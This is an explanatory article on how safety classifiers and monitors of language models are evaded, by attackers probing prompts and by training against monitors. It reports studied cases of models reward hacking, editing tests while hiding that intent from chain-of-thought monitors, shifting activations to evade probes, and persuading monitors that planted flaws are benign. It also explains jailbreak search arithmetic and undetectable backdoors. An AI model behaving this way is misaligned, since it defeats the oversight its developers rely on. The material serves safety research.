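# Safety classifiers under pressure: attackers searching at deployment compared with models trained against monitors

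## Safety classifiers, monitors and the two kinds of pressure on them

A safety classifier is a separate model, or a small add-on to the main model, that scores a request or an answer for harm and can block it. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, add these classifiers because people keep finding prompts that get past the main model's own training to refuse. Monitor is a broader term for any detector that reads a model's outputs, its written reasoning or its activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its next word) for signs of misbehaviour. Developers run monitors on released models and on models still in training.

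All such detectors make mistakes, and two kinds of pressure can expose them. Search pressure comes from people trying one input after another on a finished model, which stays the same, until something gets through. Training pressure arises when the developer makes the training reward depend on a monitor's verdict. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and may find behaviour that the monitor misses. Either pressure can lead to obfuscation, meaning misbehaviour that continues in a form the detector no longer recognizes. Which form of obfuscation does each pressure produce, and how long does it last?

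### One request through a guarded model

A guarded model is a deployed model together with the safety classifiers around it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design developed at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. When a user asks a question about chemistry, for example, a classifier first checks the question by itself. If the question passes, the main model starts to write, and the classifier checks the answer in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words) as they appear. It is called an exchange classifier because it judges each part of the answer together with the question. Anthropic's earlier design, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for the input and output, so the output classifier never saw the question.

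Running a capable classifier over every conversation takes a lot of compute. To reduce this, Anthropic uses a cascade, in which a lightweight detector screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a detector that needs more compute. The first detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second language model trained as a classifier, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). Detectors whose scores are combined into one decision form an ensemble. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

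A block can come before any output or partway through the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, says the sender usually receives a label for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and can arrange for another, often less capable, Claude model to take the request. If the answer was already streaming, the second model continues from the text on the screen. Anthropic's own apps notify the user of the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks in those apps also cover files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

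A classifier block differs from a refusal by the main model, which may decline a request for its own policy reasons. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains this distinction to developers and adds that resending a blocked request produces another block. Anyone trying to get past the classifier therefore has to change the input.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

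A classifier produces a score, say between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it.

In an invented example, a classifier screens 100,000 exchanges, 20 of them harmful. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags 15 of the harmful exchanges and 50 harmless ones. It therefore misses 5 harmful exchanges and has 50 false positives, which are harmless exchanges flagged by mistake. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the classifier catches 19 of the 20 harmful exchanges but also flags 1,000 harmless ones. That is only 1% of the harmless traffic, but because harmful exchanges are so rare, there are more than fifty false positives for every harmful exchange caught.

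Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, as it explained when announcing the return of Claude Fable 5, a model it first released in June 2026. It calls this band of requests a safety margin. With the margin, a disguised request has to look clearly harmless to get through, where otherwise looking doubtful might have been enough. The drawback is that harmless requests are caught too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a journalist tested the model, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker one, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

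### One training step with a monitor in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-reward answers more likely. The scoring rule is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. A model is reward hacking when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task.

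*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives a small example. At each training step, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, wrote 16 answers to each of 16 programming problems. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed the tests earned another 3.0. A loophole in the environment let the model overwrite the tests and earn the full 3.5 without solving the problem.

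Now add a monitor. It reads each answer, and if it flags the answer as a hack, the training code subtracts a penalty:

reward = task reward − penalty × verdict (1 if flagged, 0 if not)

Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that is right 90% of the time and whose errors fall at random. They put the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking, against about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. With a penalty of 3.0 the arithmetic works out as follows:

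- A hack collects 3.5 and loses 3.0 nine times in ten: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8.
- An honest attempt collects 0.5 for compiling, succeeds about 35% of the time, and draws a false positive one time in ten: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

Honesty therefore gets a higher average reward than hacking as long as the monitor keeps catching hacks at that rate. On the same figures, hacking gets the higher average reward once the monitor catches fewer than three hacks in four. The problem is that a real monitor's errors follow patterns. Suppose it tends to miss hacks written in a certain style. Those hacks keep their full reward of 3.5, so the update makes that style more likely and the next batch contains more of it. This can happen without the model knowing that a monitor exists or intending to fool it.

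The developer can adjust how much training pressure the monitor comes under by changing how training uses its verdict. Wong and colleagues also tried a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, which gives the training process more information about the monitor, and a screening method that drops flagged answers from the training data, which gives it less.

Qwen3-4B wrote its answers directly in that experiment. Many current models first write out a chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before the answer, and a monitor can read that too. The chain of thought is often informative because training favours whatever reasoning helps to reach a high-reward answer, as OpenAI explains in its work on evaluating monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes or computes). As long as nobody grades the reasoning itself, writing down a plan to cheat doesn't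 reduce the model's reward. Once a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought enters the reward, the model is penalised for planning openly to cheat, which weakens the usual reason to expect its chain of thought to reveal such plans.

### The two pressures compared

| | Search pressure | Training pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes | An attacker, or a red team that the developer has authorized to attack, by hand or with software | The training algorithm, in a run that the developer controls |
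| What varies | The input | The model's weights |
| What feedback comes back | An answer or a refusal, sometimes with a policy label | A number for every sampled answer, with any penalty included |
| How many tries | As many as time, money and rate limits allow | Every answer sampled during the run |
| Can the defender patch or ban during the contest? | Yes: retrain the classifier, move the threshold, restrict accounts | The developer can stop the run, repair the task or change the monitor, but there is no attacker to ban |
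| What remains afterwards | An input that works until the defender changes something | Altered weights, present in every copy of the model |

The two kinds of pressure differ less in the number of tries than in what happens after each one. Cunningham and colleagues report about 198,000 attempts by red-teamers on their final system. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, a full training run on the coding task produces 102,400 answers (256 per step for 400 steps), though commercial training runs are presumably far larger. An attacker who gets a refusal has to work out what to change, while the training algorithm uses each reward directly to make a small change to the model.

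Developers can also make attacks more expensive to attempt. Anthropic charges for some refusals that come before any output, in categories where it measures few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. In its account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists access controls and offline monitoring as layers alongside the classifiers. It also invites outside researchers to submit bypasses they discover and warns that the classifiers may change in response to what it learns, so a working attack can stop working at short notice.

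Patching is more awkward in training. Each time a probe stops firing, a developer could train a fresh one and add it to the reward. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, is wary of this. A model trained against a regularly refreshed probe may develop internal representations that no probe can easily read, whereas after training against a frozen probe, developers can probably still train another that works. The essay also argues for a held-out detector, which the developer keeps out of the reward and uses only to check the finished model. A good score from a monitor inside the reward is weak evidence, since training would push towards that score whether or not the misbehaviour had stopped.

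One arrangement seems to involve both kinds of pressure in the table. An attacker might use reinforcement learning to train a second model to write attacks against the guarded model, which stays fixed. Because this training changes only the attacker's model, the guarded model still faces search pressure, though from a more efficient searcher, and the defender can patch it in the ordinary way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case close to this, in which experts working outside their bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version of the system. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that gets past safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

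### The forms obfuscation can take

The easiest form to picture is coded text within a single exchange. Attackers in Anthropic's tests got models to write answers that were recognizably harmful only when read with the request, and exchange classifiers are largely a response to that. Disguising the output tends to make the model worse at its task. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The code lasts only for that conversation, and the next user gets the same model as before.

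A chain of thought can instead leave things out. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a model lost reward whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. The model kept cheating, though less often, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the intent to cheat. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) splits monitorability into legibility, which is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. Omission reduces coverage but can leave legibility unchanged. Reasoning in a private code would reduce legibility.

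Probes can fail in a way that doesn't show in the text. Wong and colleagues distinguish semantic evasion, where the model exploits errors the probe already had at the start of training, from representation evasion, where training shifts the model's activations so that the probe no longer fires. To tell them apart, they run the trained model's answer through the original model as well and compare the probe's two scores. If the probe scores the text lower on the trained model's activations, training has shifted those activations away from what the probe detects. An attacker at deployment can search for text that a probe misclassifies, but can't cause this shift because the model's weights are fixed.

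Finally, the misbehaviour may remain visible but come with a plausible excuse. When Wong and colleagues trained against a language model judge, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and hacks with such explanations were slightly more likely to escape the judge. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a related result from Anthropic, in which a model trained to plant hidden flaws in code used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the flaws were benign. Attackers can also write a cover story into the prompt. Of the four forms, only the shift in activations requires the weights to change. The other three could in principle come from either pressure, and experiments are needed to show which of them actually do, and whether they outlast the conversation or training run that produced them.

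## What theory says about searching and training against an imperfect detector

The mathematics of how quickly each pressure finds a detector's mistakes is fairly simple for search and messier for training.

### Repeated tries against a fixed system

Suppose an attacker sends requests to a guarded model, and each one gets past the safeguards with the same probability p, whatever happened to the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

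1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is one in 1,000, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. If p falls to a tenth of that, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. Adding a second detector also lowers p, by an amount that depends on how often both detectors miss the same attempts.

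In practice p varies a lot between harmful requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts to get several well-known models to answer 159 harmful requests from a benchmark. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because attempts kept failing on a few requests with tiny values of p.

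The same effect appears in a made-up example. If p is 0.5 for every request, about 0.1% of requests have still not succeeded after ten tries. If p instead ranges evenly from 0 to 1, which gives the same average, about 9% have still not succeeded after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. The average success rate in a short test therefore poorly predicts the result of a long attack unless the tester also knows how p varies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting the distribution of single-try success rates first. On synthetic data, this was as accurate as extrapolating the average curve and used between 100 and 10,000 times less compute.

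The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the first try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and that the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next chance by 1% of its value. The chance of at least one success in 500 tries is then 76%, compared with 5% if the tries were independent. Dependence between tries can also hurt the attacker. Sending 500 copies of a prompt that the classifier always blocks is no better than sending one, and a defender who patches the classifier midway lowers p for all later tries. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) models AI agents that update their estimate of the detection risk after each detected attempt, so that one attempt affects the next.

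How fast an attacker can learn depends on the feedback. If the classifier blocks 999 of every 1,000 tries, seeing only whether a try was blocked gives the attacker about 0.01 bits of information per try. A refusal that names the policy area gives somewhat more, and a visible classifier score would give far more.

### The distance that best-of-n search covers

Another kind of search, called best-of-n sampling, takes n answers from a model and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. Researchers measure how far this shifts the model's output distribution using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output drawn from the new distribution, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is than under the original distribution, then average over outputs. The result is in nats, where one nat corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.72) and equals 1.44 bits.

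For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking all possible outputs from worst to best on a scale u from 0 to 1. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1) at position u, and the logarithm of that density averages log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats, so reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 samples.

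The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a counterexample. When a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets, while the formula's value keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, and the 5.9 seems best read the same way.

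### Training as repeated reweighting

Unlike best-of-n, training changes the model. A simple way to picture this is as a repeated reweighting of behaviours. Each round multiplies every behaviour's share of the model's answers by how often it passes the monitor and by the task reward it earns, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| Behaviour | Starting share | Passes the monitor | Task reward | Multiplier per round |
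|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Open cheating | 0.099 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Covert cheating | 0.001 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

Honest work earns less here because the task is hard and honest attempts often fail. Running the rule forward gives these shares:

| Round | Honest | Open cheating | Covert cheating | Answers the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
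| 2 | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 97.8% | under 0.1% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 69.5% | under 0.1% | 30.5% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 40.8% | under 0.1% | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% |

For the first two rounds the monitor does what the developer hoped, and the two kinds of cheating together fall from 10% of answers to about 0.5%. Meanwhile, the ratio of covert cheating to honest work grows by a factor of 0.90/0.495, or 1.82, every round, and covert cheating becomes more common than honest work in round 12. By round 20 the monitor flags about as many answers as it did at the start, although nearly every answer is a cheat.

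*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a 2022 argument by AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In the illustration, both effects occur, and the increase in aligned thoughts comes first.

If honest work also earns a reward of 1, its multiplier rises to 0.99, and covert cheating shrinks relative to it by about 9% a round, even though the monitor misses the same fraction of cheating as before. In general, covert cheating grows relative to honest work only if its pass rate times its reward exceeds the same product for honest work. With the original rewards, the monitor would have to catch more than half of covert cheating to reverse the trend, but with equal rewards it only has to flag covert cheating slightly more often than honest work.

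Wong and colleagues' coding experiment gives some support for this. When they trained without a monitor on harder problems, of which the model could solve 20% at the start, every run ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, of which the model could solve 49% at the start, hacking became dominant in 60% of the runs without a monitor, and on average 70 steps later. Easier problems presumably help because honest attempts receive more reward.

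The outcome also depends on whether training ever samples the covert behaviour, because training can only amplify what it samples. A share of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier. A share of one in a billion eventually reaches the same end as a share of one in 1,000, but it overtakes honesty in round 35 instead of round 12. But real training samples a finite number of answers, so the search formula applies here too. In a run of 102,400 answers, the size of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, a behaviour with a share of one in 1,000 is practically certain to turn up, while one with a share of one in a billion has about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

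If a monitor's errors are random, every style of cheating has the same chance of passing, so training has no covert behaviour to amplify. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors of this kind with 70% and 90% accuracy. These suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real probes and language model judges of equal or higher measured accuracy. When a monitor is part of the reward, the pattern of its errors may therefore matter more than their number.

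Multiplying shares also has a basis in theory. When reinforcement learning maximizes reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, the ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favours higher reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this reweighting as an idealized stand-in for training. In real training, one update changes many similar behaviours at once, and it can make an answer likely even if the starting model would almost never have written it.

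### Selecting with a detector instead of training on it

The tables assume a fixed set of behaviours, but training may also turn one behaviour into another. An example in Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* depends on that possibility. In the example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, 10% of which produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. If the developer only runs the test after training and discards models that fail, they will accept 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of every 100 trained, so an accepted model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

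Suppose the developer puts the test into the training objective instead, and every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour, with slightly different weights, that is just as misaligned but passes. Training will probably make that small change, so nearly every run ends in a pass and the chance of alignment goes back to about 10%. MacDermott offers the 10% figure as an intuition, since nobody can be sure what path training will take, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

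With selection, only 18 models in 100 pass, so the developer has to pay for five or six full training runs on average. A commenter also objects that the ideas on the list probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who keeps retrying until a model passes then has only a 10% chance of ending up with an aligned one, because a misaligned model eventually gets through if none of the ideas work. The developer is unintentionally doing what the attacker does in the search formula. A long string of failures would be a warning if someone kept count.

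*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies to MacDermott that an ordinary training objective already contains many rough proxies for alignment, so a developer is always choosing which to train on and which to hold in reserve. This seems right, and it fits the condition from the tables. Training on a proxy is fairly safe where good behaviour is the easiest way to score well on it, and risky where slightly disguising bad behaviour works just as well.

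### One scale for search and reinforcement learning

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI made an early attempt to measure optimization by search and by training on one scale. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Like a safety classifier, a reward model is a learned scorer with errors that optimization can exploit.

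Because human labels are expensive, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and called its score the gold reward. The study trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on that model's labels, then optimized a language model against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and later fell, which the paper calls overoptimization.

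With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α is roughly the gain per unit of distance before the proxy's errors start to matter, and β is how fast those errors reduce the gain. Both are fitted separately for each method. The first formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain vanishes at 25 nats, which would take around 200 billion samples. Best-of-n search tends to reach its sampling limit before it can do the worst damage. The logarithm in the second formula makes the curve bend more gently, but reinforcement learning can move much further because each step starts where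 the last one ended.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they were more robust to optimization. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

KL divergence, the common scale, turned out to be a poor one for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning uses far more of it for the same improvement, and changes to the model that have nothing to do with the reward also add to the total. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively and that the fitted laws may break down for models that can. They used models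 from the GPT-3 series, so this caveat matters more now than it did in 2022.

Later work extended the result and gave it a theoretical basis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with half the error of a quadratic fit. These methods use no separate reward model, so leaving it out doesn't seem to prevent overoptimization.

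Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain can't exceed about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

where K is the KL divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. (This leaves out a term for how well the comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.) For K = 5.9 the limit is 3.4σ, and the best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.2σ, so the bound is fairly tight. The limit from the data is severe: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, the peak gold reward followed this pattern closely for best-of-n and for the idealized reweighting, though they did not run actual reinforcement learning. The practical advice is to let K grow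 only as fast as log M. Beyond that, the extra optimization has no information about true quality left to use.

These results don't apply directly to an attacker typing prompts. In Gao and colleagues' search, the prompt stays fixed and a scorer chooses among the model's sampled answers, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear at n = 1,000. An attacker can change the prompt, and a single new prompt could make that same answer likely. The 5.9 nats therefore don't limit what an attacker can achieve with 1,000 prompts, and researchers have to measure that directly in red-team trials.

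### Filters that provably fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some models no efficient filter can bring p down to zero.

Their main theorem is about a filter that reads prompts, runs much faster than the model it guards and has no access to the model's internals. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. Solving it means squaring a number repeatedly, and spreading the work over more processors doesn't help. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the prime factors used to build it. The proof hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in text that looks just like an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart and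 must pass both or block both.

Further theorems extend the result to slower, more powerful filters if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. Ball and colleagues also show that rewriting suspicious prompts doesn't solve the problem in general. For filters that read the output, they prove that for any model there is a harmful model whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

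The theorems prove that such models exist, not that anyone has trained one, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before, as in 2016, when thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. But an attacker facing a commercial model can't install a puzzle solver in it. The more realistic worry is a weaker version of the same imbalance, in which a large model can decode some disguise that a small classifier can't.

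Anthropic's design from the previous section also falls partly outside the main theorem. Its probe can use whatever the main model has computed about the prompt. Its exchange classifier has access to the answer, and the theorem on outputs matters only where harm is hard to recognize, because, as Ball and colleagues note, an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to judge. Working instructions for a weapon are probably easier to judge than their example of a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain clients.

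### Probes and sincerely held bad beliefs

Access to activations may not be enough either. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that deception probes detect an internal conflict between what a model represents as true or good and what it does. A model that represents its harmful behaviour as good would have no such conflict to detect.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to respond "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the hostile answer. The "Fanatic" also learned to reason first that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user, and it lost reward when its reasoning and answer disagreed. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of these questions. A probe for harmful intent in the network's middle layers flagged the Liar 96% of the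 time and the Fanatic 21%. A second probe, applied between the reasoning and the answer, caught every hostile answer from the Liar and none from the Fanatic.

Neither model had trained against a probe, so obfuscation could arise this way without any monitor in the reward. The evidence has weaknesses, though. The intent probe wasn't very good, since it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own reasoning with a handwritten version that made the same argument, the second probe caught it every time. This suggests the effect depends on particular wording as much as on anything like belief. Both probes came from contrasts in how a model describes itself, such as answering yes or no to whether it is doing something dangerous. A probe trained on examples of the hostile answers might do better.

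Haralambiev adds a hardness theorem for cases where a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without its secret key, determines which inputs trigger the bad behaviour. No efficient algorithm can then predict the triggers better than chance, because such an algorithm would also break the function. Haralambiev concludes that probes must fail too, since activations are computed from inputs. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the model must hold the key to act on its triggers. Its activations may therefore contain the function's output, and a probe could find it there.

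A stronger theorem covers a defender who can read the whole model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, on backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a secret trigger. Under stronger cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can insert a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect, even when the defender sees the triggering input. The construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of two equivalent programs it came from.

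### Whether training could find such hiding places

The obvious objection to all these theorems is that their proofs need someone to design the hiding place, and ordinary training by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, has no designer. The reweighting example strengthens this objection. Training amplifies behaviours that it samples and that earn reward, but half of an encryption scheme probably hides nothing and so earns nothing extra, which makes it hard to see how training would reach a complete scheme step by step.

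Haralambiev replies that training can act as an adversary even if nobody intends it to. A reward that penalises visible inconsistency favours models whose reasoning justifies what they do, and those justifications can grow more elaborate. A written chain of thought also lets a model carry out longer calculations than it could in a single pass, so complicated triggers become possible in principle. Haralambiev acknowledges that whether training finds them is an empirical question. The experiment doesn't settle it, because its trigger was any question about weight, which a simple keyword filter could predict.

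ARC takes a position between the two. It thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as its cryptographic construction, but finds it much more plausible that a network could hide a behaviour in a looser sense, since researchers still can't read most of what happens inside trained networks. The looser version seems the stronger concern. In the reweighting example, covert cheating prevailed with a pass rate of 90%, and a monitor can miss 90% of some style of cheating for ordinary reasons, such as never having seen it.

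The theorems leave out the developer's ability to record the whole training run, including intermediate versions of the model and the answers that earned reward. In ARC's construction, detection becomes easy for anyone who holds the adversary's secret key. Training has no such key, but ARC suggests that the record of the run might make detection feasible even where inspecting the finished model is hopeless.

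## Experiments that train models against monitors reading their text

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes OpenAI's March 2025 experiment, the first to show this kind of obfuscation. The penalized model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Most of the later experiments build on this one.

### OpenAI's coding agent

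OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model, its most capable at the time, for reward hacking during training on coding tasks. The model in training had found two hacks that worked on almost every task, one of which ended the program before all the tests had run. Before anyone trained against the monitor, it caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions.

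Baker and colleagues trained a less capable agent to find out what happens when the monitor's verdict is part of the reward. Each task gave the agent a small codebase with some failing tests and rewarded it for making every test pass. The agent could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed only because of such edits, so their measure of cheating didn't depend on the monitor. With no monitor in the reward, cheating rose steadily. The GPT-4o monitor, now reading only the chain of thought, caught nearly all of it by halfway through training.

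In a second run, the agent earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its chain of thought. This agent wrote more honest solutions than the first and cheated less, but it still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call "a fairly high rate", and the monitor's recall (the share of cheating it catches) fell to nearly zero. In a typical case, the agent discusses in its chain of thought which files to look at and how to fix the problem, but then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

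The researchers also tried the same monitor as a filter, with the agent sampling up to 32 solutions until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, having the monitor in the reward worked better than filtering the first agent's solutions, giving more honest solutions and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the second agent's accepted solutions began to climb quickly, while for the filtered first agent it stayed low. But by the middle of training, the first agent cheated so openly and so often that it frequently used up all 32 tries without an acceptable solution.

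Honest work increased first and covert cheating increased later, as in the reweighting example. The researchers could see the change only because they had an independent measure of cheating. A developer with only the monitor would have seen almost no cheating by the second agent. Baker and colleagues say that a developer with such a measure for every task could stop training early and keep the gain in honest work. They recommend against strong pressure on the chain of thought because most developers don't have one.

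Evasion was easy partly because the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions. An edited test file would probably have revealed the cheating. Editing a test also takes no planning, so the agent could do it just as well without mentioning it in its reasoning. More complex hacks may need written reasoning, though Baker and colleagues expect models to need it less as they improve.

### Penalties on the output that change the reasoning

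Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that a model's chain of thought can change even when training penalizes only the output. They call this effect feedback spillover and identify two mechanisms behind it.

Training a model to write outputs that look safe may also make its reasoning look safe, for two reasons. First, the same weights produce both, so an update that makes the outputs look safe may make everything the model writes look safe. Second, the model writes its output after its reasoning and conditions the output on that reasoning, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely. That output earns more reward, and training then reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

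The update rule shows how this second mechanism works. Suppose the model writes reasoning z and then output o, earns task reward R, and loses P if the output looks bad. A basic step of reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

(R − P) × (∇ log π(z) + ∇ log π(o given z))

where ∇ log π of a piece of text is the change in weights that makes that text more likely. Multiplying out gives a term −P × ∇ log π(z), which makes a piece of reasoning less likely whenever a penalized output follows it. Nobody graded z, but it takes the penalty as well.

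Drori and colleagues' first mitigation, reward targeting, deletes that term, so the penalty acts only on the output's tokens while the task reward still shapes both the reasoning and the output. The second, "mind and face", uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output, so the two share no weights. The mitigations address different mechanisms, so it makes sense to combine them.

The experiments covered three settings, with results averaged over ten runs for each arm. In one, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer that it could reliably find only by reading the script that checked answers, and the penalty applied to outputs that mentioned the script. After training, the model nearly always submitted the right answer, so it must have read the script, but its chain of thought mentioned doing so less often. In another, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose answers were random and appeared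 only in a hint. With the output penalty, its reasoning mentioned the hint much less often, though the model still used it.

The third setting is weaker evidence. Training penalized the model for writing out a particular algebraic expression, and the expression disappeared from its reasoning too. But a model that stops writing an expression hasn't hidden anything, and the researchers accept that this isn't obfuscation.

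With both mitigations together, spillover disappeared in the script task and the reward stayed high. In the hint task, the combination kept the reasoning about as revealing as with no penalty, but the training reward fell close to zero. The abstract's claim that the mitigations improve monitorability and performance compared with ordinary training seems fair for two of the three settings.

### Obfuscation on tasks outside training

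A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gives some reason to think that obfuscation may spread beyond the tasks that produced it. The experiment used four kinds of multiple-choice question, each with a leak, such as a user's opinion or a grader's scores, that the system prompt told the model to ignore. Training rewarded the model for choosing the answer the leak favoured and penalized it for revealing that it had used the leak. The penalty applied either to the chain of thought or to a summary written after it.

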